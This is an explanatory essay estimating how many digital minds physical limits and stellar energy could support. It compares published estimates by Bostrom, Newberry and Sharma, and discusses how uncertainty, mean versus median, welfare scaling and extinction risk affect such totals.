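Reaching the full multiplier would take an extremely long time, because the computer's own heat keeps it warmer than its surroundings. One of their examples is a civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster that converts its ordinary matter into about 1.8 × 10^62 joules. The table shows how many bits that energy could erase at different temperatures.

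| Temperature (kelvin) | What it corresponds to | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | A warm room | 6 × 10^82 |
| 3 | Space today | 6 × 10^84 |
| 8 × 10^-6 | Using up the energy in 10^33 years | 3 × 10^90 |
| 10^-8 | Errors no longer come mainly from heat | 2 × 10^93 |
| 2.7 × 10^-30 | The final temperature | 7 × 10^114 |

(For the third row, Sandberg and colleagues print 10^80, but their own figures for power, temperature and duration give about 10^90.)

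In the last row, the computer would have to pause for 10^17 years after each erasure while the heat escaped. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 kelvin more realistic, which reduces the gain over today from 10^30 to about 3 × 10^8. Even then the computer would have to run for more than 10^44 years. The protons in its hardware might decay long before that, and the paper gives 10^34 years as a possible deadline.

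The argument also assumes that a civilisation can turn any kind of matter into energy. Stars lose less than a thousandth of their mass by shining, so such a civilisation would lose little by letting them burn while it waited. A civilisation that could use only starlight or nuclear fusion would lose most of its fuel.

### Putting the entropy somewhere else

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept the Landauer limit but reject the premise that entropy from erased bits can go only into the background radiation. They argue that the 10^30 result depends on assuming an odd kind of energy store, which can provide a great deal of work but can't absorb any entropy, whereas real matter can usually do both.

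Bennett and colleagues argue that the resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the sky. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that an ordered reservoir could be used to erase bits, but thought that making one would take work unless an untapped natural one already existed. Bennett and colleagues reply that today's universe is full of untapped reservoirs, because so much of its matter is out of equilibrium.

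Suppose a civilisation has two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin. An engine running between them can do work, and the civilisation uses that work to erase bits, putting the resulting entropy back into the blocks. Both end up at 250 kelvin. Their total energy hasn't changed, but their entropy has risen by

ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 0.45 joules per kelvin

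which is enough to absorb 4.7 × 10^22 erased bits. The temperature of the sky never enters the calculation. If someone had simply pushed the blocks together, they would also have reached 250 kelvin, without erasing anything.

Using the blocks early doesn't reduce the total number of bits the civilisation can erase either. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, it could still erase 1.628 × 10^25 bits by releasing the remaining heat of the two blocks, now at 250 kelvin, into a 3-kelvin sky. If it had saved the blocks for this from the start, it would have erased 1.633 × 10^25. The difference is exactly the 4.7 × 10^22 bits it erased earlier, whatever the sky's temperature.

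Waiting does allow more erasures once everything within reach has settled to one temperature and the only remaining difference is between that matter and the sky. In the example, most of the erasures come from this last stage, and a sky at 10^-8 kelvin would increase them by a factor of about 300 million. Bennett and colleagues agree that their model gives such a gain, but they argue that a civilisation could put off this stage by enclosing part of the background radiation in an insulated box, letting the sky outside cool, and using the box as another reservoir. It would have a reason to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up the differences within it.

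The reply therefore undermines the explanation for the missing aliens more than the large totals. Civilisations have no reason to stay idle now and some reason to act soon, because stars are constantly wasting negentropy. But a patient civilisation could still do far more computing in a cold future than it does today. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether that gain would remain in a more realistic model, with imperfect insulation, atoms of finite size and heat that escapes ever more slowly. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised his argument fairly, but that doesn't mean he accepted their criticism.

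Colder places to put entropy may also exist already. Sandberg and colleagues mention supermassive black holes, whose temperature falls as their mass rises. By their formula, one with a billion times the Sun's mass is at about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin, and will stay colder than the cosmic background for another 520 billion years. If a civilisation could use it as a heat sink, it could immediately get much of the benefit of waiting for the universe to cool. Speed would again be a problem, because a computer that cold would give off heat extremely slowly.

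### Limits on any computer

Some physicists have calculated limits that hold for any computer, reversible or not. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinct state to another, πħ/2E, where E is its energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram, counting all its mass as energy. The result is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. (Earley's version of the limit is a quarter of that.)

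If C is 10^15, one kilogram could do the arithmetic for 5 × 10^35 minds, but it would have enough memory for far fewer. Lloyd also calculated that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can store only about 10^31 bits, which is enough for about 10^15 emulations at 10^15 bytes each.

Lloyd's limit assumes that all of the kilogram's mass has been converted into energy that does useful computing. Matter in that state would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, which nobody knows how to contain or program. The speed limit also leaves out power supply and the removal of waste heat, which Earley shows are much tighter constraints on any large computer that has to keep running. No kilogram can exceed Lloyd's limit, but the limit is no reason to expect a real computer to come close.

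Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated a limit on all future computation in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, which they put at about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The acceleration also sets the final temperature of 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Dividing the energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives about 10^120 erased bits. If each operation erases one bit, that is also the maximum number of operations, enough for about 3 × 10^95 century-long lives with C at 10^15.

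This assumes that the acceleration continues unchanged and that the civilisation gathers all the energy it can reach and uses all of it at the final temperature. It also counts only erasures, so a reversible computer could do more. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, use physical limits to argue that the value anyone can create is finite. Their argument works even if those limits are far above what anyone could achieve, but an estimate of how many minds there will be needs limits much closer to what is achievable. At 10^-8 kelvin, the temperature that Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic, Krauss and Starkman's energy would allow about 4 × 10^98 erasures, fewer by a factor of more than 10^21.

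## How many minds the energy of stars could run

If computing keeps growing at its present rate, in roughly a century it will need more power than the Earth receives from the Sun, according to calculations by Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues described in *A Black Cloud of Computation* (Centauri Dreams, 2021). The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson described how a civilisation might catch nearly all of it by surrounding the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors, now known as a Dyson sphere. A Dyson sphere would supply about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses today.

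Several writers have estimated how many digital minds a hypothetical Dyson sphere could run. Their estimates range from 4 × 10^22 to 10^29 minds per star.

### Bostrom's two estimates

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom sought a cautious estimate of how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support. He assumed it contains about 10^13 stars, each able to power a computer that performs 10^42 operations per second. He took the computing speed from Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), which proposes a computer made of several Dyson spheres nested around one star. With C at 10^17, each star could run 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each life lasts a century, that is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29. He thought simulating convincing surroundings for these minds would take little extra computation.

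Bostrom rejected a much higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, who had calculated that the same supercluster could support at least 10^46 lives per century. Ćirković's method assumes that a civilisation could use everything now lost to rising entropy, and no known technology comes close to doing this.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered many more stars and much more efficient computers. The calculation goes like this:

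- A Dyson sphere collects about 10^26 watts, which powers 10^47 operations per second.
- Self-copying spacecraft reach about 10^20 stars, for a total of 10^67 operations per second.
- A typical star shines steadily for about 10^18 seconds, or 30 billion years, which allows 10^85 operations altogether.
- An emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, so a life of a hundred years takes about 10^27 operations.
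- Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

A century is closer to 3 × 10^9 seconds than to 10^9, so the last two steps should give about 3 × 10^57 lives, a small difference for estimates of this kind. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, makes clear that Bostrom means both totals as minimums. The same 10^85 operations could simulate every nerve signal in the history of life on Earth at least 10^41 times, based on Bostrom's highest estimate of the operations needed for one such simulation.

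### Newberry's and Sharma's estimates

Newberry extends his method for the Earth to whole stars, assuming that digital minds get 1% of the starlight and use 20 watts each. Unlike his calculation for the Earth, this one does divide the available power by 20 watts. It gives about 10^23 minds per star, 10^34 for the Milky Way and 10^44 for all the galaxies he expects a civilisation to reach. He multiplies the last figure by about 10^10 centuries to get 10^54 lives.

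To estimate how long a galactic civilisation might last, Newberry takes the midpoint between 2.5 billion years and ten trillion years, by which time few new stars will form. He then halves it to allow for the chance that empty space is unstable and will one day collapse, destroying everything in it. This gives about 2.5 trillion years, but he later gives the duration as 50 trillion. He also puts the number of galaxies at four billion in one place and eight billion in another. Together, these inconsistencies could change his total about fortyfold.

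Sharma estimates that one star could power 4 × 10^22 brain-equivalents, with C at 10^16 and 2026 hardware. He extends this to a galaxy with 10^11 times the Sun's output, which would support 4 × 10^33. He calls everything beyond the planetary scale a thought experiment. He says that if only 1% of a star's power went to computing, each inhabitant would still have several billion brain-equivalents, but for a population of ten billion, his figures give nearly 40 billion each.

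The table compares the four estimates. The power per mind assumes that every star is as bright as the Sun.

| | Share of starlight | Power per mind | Minds per star | Stars | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | All | 40 watts | 10^25 | 10^13 | One century | 10^38 lives |
| Bostrom, 2014 | All | 4 milliwatts | 10^29 | 10^20 | 3 × 10^8 centuries | 10^58 lives |
| Newberry | 1% | 20 watts | 10^23 | 10^21 | 10^10 centuries | 10^54 lives |
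| Sharma | All | 10 kilowatts | 4 × 10^22 | 10^11 | One moment | 4 × 10^33 minds |

### Why the estimates differ

Bostrom raised his estimate of minds per star ten-thousandfold between 2003 and 2014, because he assumed more efficient computers. In 2003 he relied on a particular design for a computer around a star. In 2014 he assumed a computer close to the Landauer limit, which would be 100,000 times as efficient. He also raised C, the computation one mind needs, from 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, which reduced the increase in minds per star from 100,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

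The similarity between Newberry's and Sharma's figures per star is a coincidence. Each of Newberry's minds uses 1/500 as much power as one of Sharma's, but he gives them only 1/100 of the starlight. If both had used the same share of starlight, Newberry's figure would be 500 times Sharma's.

Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives is higher than Newberry's 10^54 almost entirely because Bostrom assumes each mind uses a few milliwatts, while Newberry assumes 20 watts. Their total energy supplies are similar, at roughly 10^64 joules. Newberry assumes about ten times as many stars and a period about thirty times as long, but he also assumes that only 1% of the starlight is used, which offsets most of that increase.

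Newberry uses a period of a trillion years, which is longer than a star like the Sun can shine. But 1% of the Sun's present output over that time adds up to about as much energy as the Sun will release in its whole life, so a civilisation could reach his total if it stored the energy or the fuel for later. It could also rely on small, dim stars, which burn their fuel slowly enough to last for trillions of years, but these give off much less than 10^26 watts.

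### One erased bit per operation

Bostrom's 2014 figure of 10^47 operations per second is close to the Landauer limit for a computer powered by a star like the Sun. At 300 kelvin, a joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, according to both Sharma and Centauri Dreams. The Sun's output is therefore enough to erase at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second, so at Bostrom's rate each operation can erase only about one bit.

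A mind that takes 10^18 operations per second needs at least 3 milliwatts or so if each operation erases one bit. Bostrom's value of C matches Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network. That figure counts floating-point operations, and even an 8-bit multiplication erases about 512 bits in an efficient digital circuit. Bostrom's assumptions about efficiency are therefore about as optimistic as physics allows for a computer that erases information at room temperature. He calls them "quite conservative", which is true in that they leave out reversible computing and colder surroundings.

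The table recalculates the number of minds per star for other values of C and the energy per operation. The third row uses a 200-fold improvement on 2026 hardware, which Epoch AI's study suggests is possible for conventional chips.

| Hardware | Operations per second per star | Minds at C = 10^15 | Minds at C = 10^18 | Minds at C = 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One erasure per operation | 10^47 | 10^32 | 10^29 | 10^25 |
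| 512 erasures per operation | 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Conventional chips at their limit | 8 × 10^40 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^18 |
| 2026 hardware | 4 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^16 |

Multiplying any of these numbers by 10^29 gives the total number of lives for the stars and period Bostrom assumes. At 512 erasures per operation, his total of 10^58 lives falls to about 3 × 10^55. Lowering C to Carlsmith's 10^15 then raises it to 3 × 10^58. Bostrom's total may therefore be about right for computers near the Landauer limit, because he may have overestimated C by about as much as he underestimated the energy per operation. If C is instead 10^22, for a model with full electrical detail, the total is 3 × 10^51.

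Hardware efficiency affects the number of minds even more than C does. The top row requires hardware about 300 million times as efficient as Sharma's 2026 figure, and nobody has a working design for it. Yet even the smallest number in the table, for very detailed emulations on present hardware, is five million times the number of people alive today.

### Material for the hardware

A computer that runs on a star's whole energy output also has to get rid of that much heat. At 300 kelvin, this takes about 8 × 10^23 square metres of outward-facing surface, which is three times the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. If each square metre weighed a kilogram, the structure would weigh somewhat more than Mars.

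Running the computer colder takes much more material. At 30 kelvin, each joule can erase ten times as many bits as at room temperature, but the radiating surface has to be ten thousand times as large. At a kilogram per square metre, the surface would have over four times Jupiter's mass. Thinner radiators would reduce the mass, but cooling the computer far below room temperature still might not be worthwhile near a star.

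Memory may be a bigger problem. An emulation that stores 10^15 bytes would fill a thousand one-terabyte memory cards, which together weigh about 250 grams. For Sharma's 4 × 10^22 minds per star, the cards would weigh about a seventh as much as the Moon. For Bostrom's 10^29, they would weigh as much as 13 Jupiters. Turning all of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars into memory cards would provide enough for only about 5 × 10^25 emulations. Such cards are also far too slow to run an emulation at human speed.

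Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) also find that material is a problem. In *Matrioshka Brain*, a short paper from the University of Leicester, they calculate that a Matrioshka brain could have 9 × 10^18 times the computing power of the fastest supercomputer of the time, or about 10^36 FLOP/s, but that building one would take more resources than are currently available. Their figure is well below Sharma's, but if C is 10^15, it would still be enough for 10^21 minds.

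Better memory could remove this limit. If engineers could store each bit in a hundred silicon atoms, the memory for Bostrom's 10^29 emulations would weigh about a twentieth as much as the Moon. A civilisation could also run fewer minds faster. At a thousand times human speed, 10^26 minds would live through as many subjective years as 10^29 minds at normal speed, with a thousandth of the memory. A shortage of material therefore limits how many minds can exist at once much more than it limits the total time they experience.

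Minds built like language models can share most of their memory, so for them the energy supply would probably run short before the material.

### Fuel other than starlight

A star radiates only a small part of the energy in its matter. The Sun's mass is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^47 joules, but in ten billion years the Sun gives off about 10^44 joules.

Newberry suggests that a civilisation might get more energy from matter by feeding it into black holes. Matter heats up as it spirals in, and can release roughly 6% to 40% of its mass as energy before it disappears. This would give at least 60 to 400 times as much energy as starlight. Bostrom mentions dark matter as another possible source. There is several times as much of it as ordinary matter, but physicists don't know what it consists of or how to use it as fuel.

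Krauss and Starkman's estimate of all the energy a civilisation could ever collect, 3.5 × 10^67 joules, is about 3,500 times the energy of the starlight in Bostrom's calculation. If a civilisation could use that much, and spent the same energy on each life, Bostrom's 10^58 lives would become about 3 × 10^61. Stars already release energy as starlight, but to get the rest, a civilisation would have to take stars apart or move their gas to a black hole.

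A star gives off energy at a fixed rate, which limits how many minds a Dyson sphere can run at once. Someone with a store of fuel can choose between running many minds for a short time and fewer for longer. On ordinary hardware, either choice allows the same number of century-long lives. Cold surroundings or reversible machines would favour using the fuel slowly.

### How many stars a civilisation could reach

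The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and some are already too far for any spacecraft to reach. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, and that probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2 × 10^20. The total of 10^58 lives assumes a speed close to the higher one. At the lower speed, the total would be less than a tenth as large.

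Doubling a probe's speed increases the number of stars within reach more than thirtyfold. The doubled distance alone would increase the volume of space within reach eightfold. The rest of the gain probably comes from the expansion of the universe, which slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it and holds back slow probes more than fast ones.

Newberry uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are reachable in principle. He assumes that the number actually reached is equally likely to be anywhere from the number in our small local group up to this limit. He notes that it might be better to treat every speed of expansion as equally likely, which would roughly halve the expected number. He also assumes that each galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way, although galaxies vary greatly in size.

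All four estimates assume the average star is about as bright as the Sun. Most stars are red dwarfs, which give off less than a tenth as much light, though a few very bright stars make up some of the difference, so the published figures may be several times too high. Stars also keep burning while the probes travel, and reaching the farthest galaxies would take billions of years.

Newberry cites work by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong showing that known physics permits travel between galaxies. He acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than a probe that had made the trip. Two craft launched in the 1970s have left the solar system, but at a tiny fraction of the speed Bostrom assumes. *Superintelligence 8* mentions follow-up studies that Sandberg has proposed, including better measurements of the distribution of large particles between stars and galaxies. At close to the speed of light, hitting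 even a small grain could destroy a probe.

Other civilisations could claim many of the stars first. In 2003 Bostrom gave this as a reason for counting only the Virgo Supercluster, because we can be less sure that a larger region will still be unsettled when we arrive. His 2014 total of 10^58 lives covers a far larger region and assumes that there are no other civilisations in the observable universe. If others took 99.9% of the stars, the number of lives descended from our civilisation would fall to 10^55. The total number of minds in the universe might not fall, because the other civilisations could run digital minds too.

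These doubts about stars matter less than they might seem to. Counting only the stars in our supercluster, rather than all those in the reachable universe, reduces the total by a factor of ten million. Raising C from 10^15 to 10^22 reduces it by the same factor.

### Biological lives on the same resources

Bostrom also estimates how many biological people the same stars could support. In the 2014 version, he assumes that a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet and that each planet holds a billion people for a billion years. This gives about 10^35 lives, so his estimate for digital minds is 10^23 times larger.

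Much of that factor comes from the scenario's sparse population. Nine tenths of the stars have no inhabitants, and an inhabited planet has fewer people than the Earth has now. Bostrom notes that a civilisation could instead build O'Neill cylinders, which are huge rotating space habitats, and so support about 10^43 lives. Digital minds would then increase the total by a factor of 10^15. As Newberry points out, Bostrom didn't mean the larger ratio as a general rule for converting biological lives into digital ones.

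Digital minds have a much smaller advantage in Newberry's own comparison. The Earth supports 11 billion people in his model. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives, so he estimates that its full output could support 2 × 10^19 people. His figure for digital minds is 10^23, about 5,000 times as many. This comparison allots 19 megawatts of sunlight to each biological person and two kilowatts to each digital mind, which uses 20 watts of that share.

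A human body runs on about 100 watts, five times as much as its brain. If a digital mind uses 20 watts, like a human brain, most of its energy advantage over a biological person comes from avoiding the energy lost in feeding people with sunlight, much of which falls on oceans, deserts and leaves that nobody eats. A civilisation that could make food efficiently from electricity would reduce those losses and support far more biological people per star. But at Bostrom's 4 milliwatts per mind, a digital population could still be about 25,000 times as large as a biological one that wasted no energy.

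## Combining the factors and reading the total

Each factor in the formula N = f × P × η / C is uncertain, so multiplying single best guesses gives an answer that looks far more certain than it is. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly this can mislead users of the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains.

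The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and almost no chance of being empty. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but many draws include several very small factors.

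### How errors combine

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log N = log f + log P + log η − log C

A tenfold error in any factor therefore changes N by one order of magnitude. Two tenfold errors can make N wrong by a factor of a hundred, or they can cancel. If the errors are independent, their typical combined size in orders of magnitude is the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of three and four orders of magnitude combine to five. Errors of one and four combine to about 4.1, so the larger error matters most and removing the smaller one barely improves the estimate.

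The table applies this rule to the number of minds running in 2030 and in a distant interstellar future. It assumes that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, though most people who proposed these ranges didn't give a probability for them.

| Factor | Range for 2030 | Width (orders of magnitude) | Share of the squared error | Range for the far future | Width | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
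| P | 60 to 200 gigawatts | 0.5 | 1% | 10^13 to 10^20 stars like the Sun | 7 | 39% |
| η (per joule) | 10^11 to 10^13 | 2 | 11% | 2 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^20 | 6 | 29% |
| f | 0.0004% to 4% | 4 | 44% | Five orders of magnitude | 5 | 20% |
| C (per second) | 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 | 44% | 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 | 13% |
| N | | 6.0 | | | 11.2 | |

For 2030, P is the power that data centres use, and f combines AI's share of their computing with Shiller's range for the share of AI computing that runs minds. For the far future, f combines Shiller's range with Sharma's long-run range of 0.1% to 50% for the share of energy that goes to computing. The efficiencies range from the limit for conventional chips to one erased bit per operation.

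With middle values for every factor, about 40,000 minds would be running in 2030, and the 90% range is 40 to 40 million. Learning C exactly would narrow that range from 6.0 orders of magnitude to 4.5, while learning η exactly would narrow it only to 5.7. The number of minds that could run on all the world's AI computing doesn't depend on the share people choose to give to minds, and C causes about four fifths of the remaining squared error in that estimate.

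In the far future, C matters much less than the number of stars and the efficiency of the hardware. Even for one star whose entire output runs minds, efficiency accounts for more than two thirds of the squared error. These ranges also leave out the possibility that nobody ever settles another star, because a logarithmic scale cannot include zero. An estimate has to give that probability separately.

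Sharma puts the joint uncertainty in his estimates at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in each direction. This covers mainly C and AI's share of computing, and is close to the 2.2 that the table's method gives for capacity in 2030. He also says that, even with this uncertainty, the Earth already supplies tens of millions of brain-equivalents, but his own estimate for 2024 goes no higher than about ten million.

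### Factors that move together

The square-root rule fails if the factors are linked. C and η are linked because a more detailed model of the brain may need different hardware. At 10^12 operations per joule, a spiking emulation that needs 10^18 operations per second would draw a megawatt. But its scattered memory reads might lower the efficiency to 10^11 and raise the power to ten megawatts.

The link can also work the other way. An analogue chip could have circuits whose currents follow the same equations as the currents in a neuron. A more detailed model might then count as many more FLOP/s without using much more power. The brain is an extreme case, because it draws 20 watts whether we estimate that it performs 10^15 operations per second or 10^22. Any error in C therefore produces an equal error in the brain's estimated efficiency, and the two cancel when we divide C by efficiency to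 get power.

If w_C and w_η are the widths of the two ranges and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of C and η, then

combined width = √(w_C² + w_η² − 2ρ × w_C × w_η)

With the table's widths for 2030, C and η have a combined width of 4.5 orders of magnitude if they are independent. This falls to 3.5 if higher values of C tend to go with more efficient hardware (ρ = 0.5), and rises to 5.3 if ρ = −0.5.

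The factors in estimates of lives over time can also depend on each other. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises a model of biological catastrophes for separately estimating how often they happen and how many future lives each would cost. If catastrophes are more frequent, fewer future lives remain for each one to take. Newberry treats the creation of digital minds as independent of how far a civilisation spreads, although he notes that digital minds would make settling space easier. If so, futures in which civilisation reaches the most stars would also tend to have the most digital minds, and the range of possible totals would be wider than his method implies.

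### The mean and the median

The expected number of minds is the probability-weighted average over all the possibilities. It can be far larger than the number at the median C, because N is proportional to 1/C. If C is a tenth of its median, N is ten times as large as at the median, and if C is ten times its median, N is a tenth as large. If these two cases are equally likely, their average is about five times the number at the median.

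Suppose C has a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 10^15 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, then

mean of 1/C = (1 / median C) × exp((s × ln 10)² / 2)

If s is 2, the last term is about 40,000. A gigawatt data centre that performs 10^12 operations per joule would run a million minds at the median C, but the expected number of minds would be 40 billion.

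Half of that expected number comes from values of C below about 600,000 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an early home computer and a three-thousandth of what a simple model of a fruit fly's brain needs. The distribution gives such values a probability of only about two in a million, but they weigh heavily in the average because they would allow so many minds. It includes them only because a bell curve never quite reaches zero, not because of evidence about minds that run on such slow computers.

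Ruling out very low values of C sharply lowers the mean of 1/C. The table shows how many times larger that mean is than 1/C at C = 10^15, after discarding all values of C below a given floor.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | No floor | Floor at 10^10 | Floor at 10^12 | Floor at 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 720 | 41 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^10 | 1,900 | 47 | 7 |

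(If we raise the values below the floor to the floor instead of discarding them, the 41 becomes about 105.)

The left-hand column has an odd consequence for someone who becomes more open to the idea that a mind needs detailed chemistry. They might widen the distribution from two orders of magnitude to three. Because the curve is symmetric, this also makes minds that need very little hardware more likely, and the expected number of minds rises by a factor of more than 500,000. A distribution with a longer tail on the high side than on the low side would avoid this.

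A floor of 10^12 operations per second is reasonable for matching human performance, since published estimates of the brain's computation rarely go lower. But a language model with 7 billion parameters needs only 4 × 10^10 operations per second to produce text at the speed of speech, and anyone who counts it as a mind has to put the floor at least that low. The expected number of minds therefore depends mostly on the least computationally demanding system that the estimator would call a mind.

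Sandberg and colleagues' model of the Drake equation has a similar gap between the mean, 27 million civilisations in our galaxy, and the median, 0.32. They note that a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, but that one very uncertain factor can prevent this even with seven factors. The formula for N has only four, so any odd shape in the distribution of C would show up in N.

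### Reporting an estimate

The median and a range describe an estimate like this much better than the mean. If every factor is lognormal, the mean for 2030 is about 280 million minds, roughly 7,000 times the median. That is well above the top of the 90% range, and the true number has less than a 2% chance of exceeding it. Anyone who reports a mean should also give the floor on C and show how the mean changes with it.

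The probability of passing a threshold is often more useful and depends much less on the extremes. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 22% chance that more than a million minds will be running in 2030, and less than a 1% chance of more than a billion.

Estimating each target separately is also better than averaging across them. If a gigawatt could run ten million artificial workers or a thousand copied people, the average would be about five million, which is wrong for both.

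Anyone making an estimate also needs to state whether they are counting models or conversations. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) finds it coherent to hold that a cluster interweaving many conversations contains many minds, and equally coherent to hold that it contains at most one. Better measurements of C or η wouldn't settle which view is right.

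### Choosing how large to make a mind

So far we have treated C as an unknown fact, but for artificial minds it will partly be a choice. If a company can run a worker on 10^15 operations per second or a slightly less capable one on 10^13, it may well prefer a hundred of the second kind. Newberry points out that engineers could also redesign minds based on human brains to waste less energy. Other companies might choose larger minds for jobs that need them. We can learn from neuroscience what a brain requires, but these choices will depend on prices, laws and what customers want.

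If people make minds of several sizes, those that need the least computing will make up most of the total. Suppose half of the gigawatt data centre's computing runs minds at 10^13 operations per second and the other half runs minds at 10^17. The first half holds 50 million minds and the second holds 5,000. The total number of minds is the data centre's computing multiplied by the average of 1/C, weighted by each kind's share of the computing. This average is high because the small minds actually exist, whereas an average over a probability distribution for C may be high only because of the distribution's shape.

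### Whether numbers track welfare

A larger number of minds doesn't necessarily mean more welfare. In calculating the totals, Newberry assumes that a life equivalent to a human one will remain a meaningful moral unit over billions of years. Shulman and Bostrom give many reasons why digital minds might not fit this unit. For example, they suggest evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our greatest pleasures, because an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing in moments, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures are as strong as our worst pains. They could also create minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

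Shulman and Bostrom also ask how welfare changes with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the computing needed to run the mind, a given amount of computing produces the most welfare in vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. It would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

To see how much this matters, suppose that welfare per mind is proportional to C^a for some unknown exponent a. If T is the total computing available, there are T/C minds, so total welfare is proportional to

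(T / C) × C^a = T × C^(a − 1)

The table applies this to the gigawatt data centre, counting the welfare of a mind with C at 10^15 as one unit.

| C (operations per second) | Minds | Total welfare if a = 0.5 | Total welfare if a = 1 | Total welfare if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
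| 10^17 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

In the last column, the data centre with the fewest minds has the most welfare. In the middle column, total welfare doesn't depend on C, so uncertainty about how many minds the data centre holds doesn't affect it. Even when a is 0.5, a hundred times as many minds produce only ten times as much welfare.

This suggests estimating welfare per operation and multiplying it by total operations, without counting minds. But nobody has a principled way to estimate welfare per operation, which is probably more uncertain than the number of minds. We can count the parts of a brain, but we have no comparable way to measure how well or badly a program's life goes. Welfare per mind could also be negative, in which case a larger population would be worse.

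The number of minds matters more directly where rules give each individual an equal share. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. If digital minds can copy themselves quickly, the payment would soon have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Equal votes would give digital minds political control once they were the majority. One possible remedy is to require anyone who creates copies to split their vote with them, so that copying brings no extra power.

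### Resting decisions on the total

Some people use the largest totals in arguments about what to do now. *Digital minds are most of what matters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the estimate of 10^58 future lives, though it warns readers not to take the number "too literally". If that many lives are at stake, even a tiny chance of improving the outcome can seem more important than anything else.

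Thorstad argues that such calculations leave out several things that make the totals smaller. One is the continuing risk of extinction. Suppose a civilisation could support a fixed number of lives per century and has the same risk r of dying out in every century. Over a very long period,

expected lives = lives per century × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 1% per century, the civilisation can expect only 99 centuries' worth of lives. That would reduce Newberry's total for digital minds around the Sun, which assumes 10^7 centuries, from 10^30 lives to about 10^25. Lowering the risk to 0.1% raises the total only to 10^26. The expected survival time at that risk is about 100,000 years, which is too short to reach most other galaxies.

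This also affects how much good anyone can do by reducing extinction risk. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could hold 10^16 future lives, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving long enough for that many lives requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. People alive today can reduce the risk in their own century but have little control over the millions of centuries after it.

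Thorstad's other objection is that these totals are estimates of how many people could exist, not how many will. One demographic projection he cites predicts that only 20 to 30 billion more humans will be born because birth rates are falling. He makes this case only for biological humans, and notes that digital minds programmed to value expansion would be much more likely to approach the maximum. But someone would have to program them that way, and Shiller's forecasts suggest that demand may limit their numbers before computing power does.

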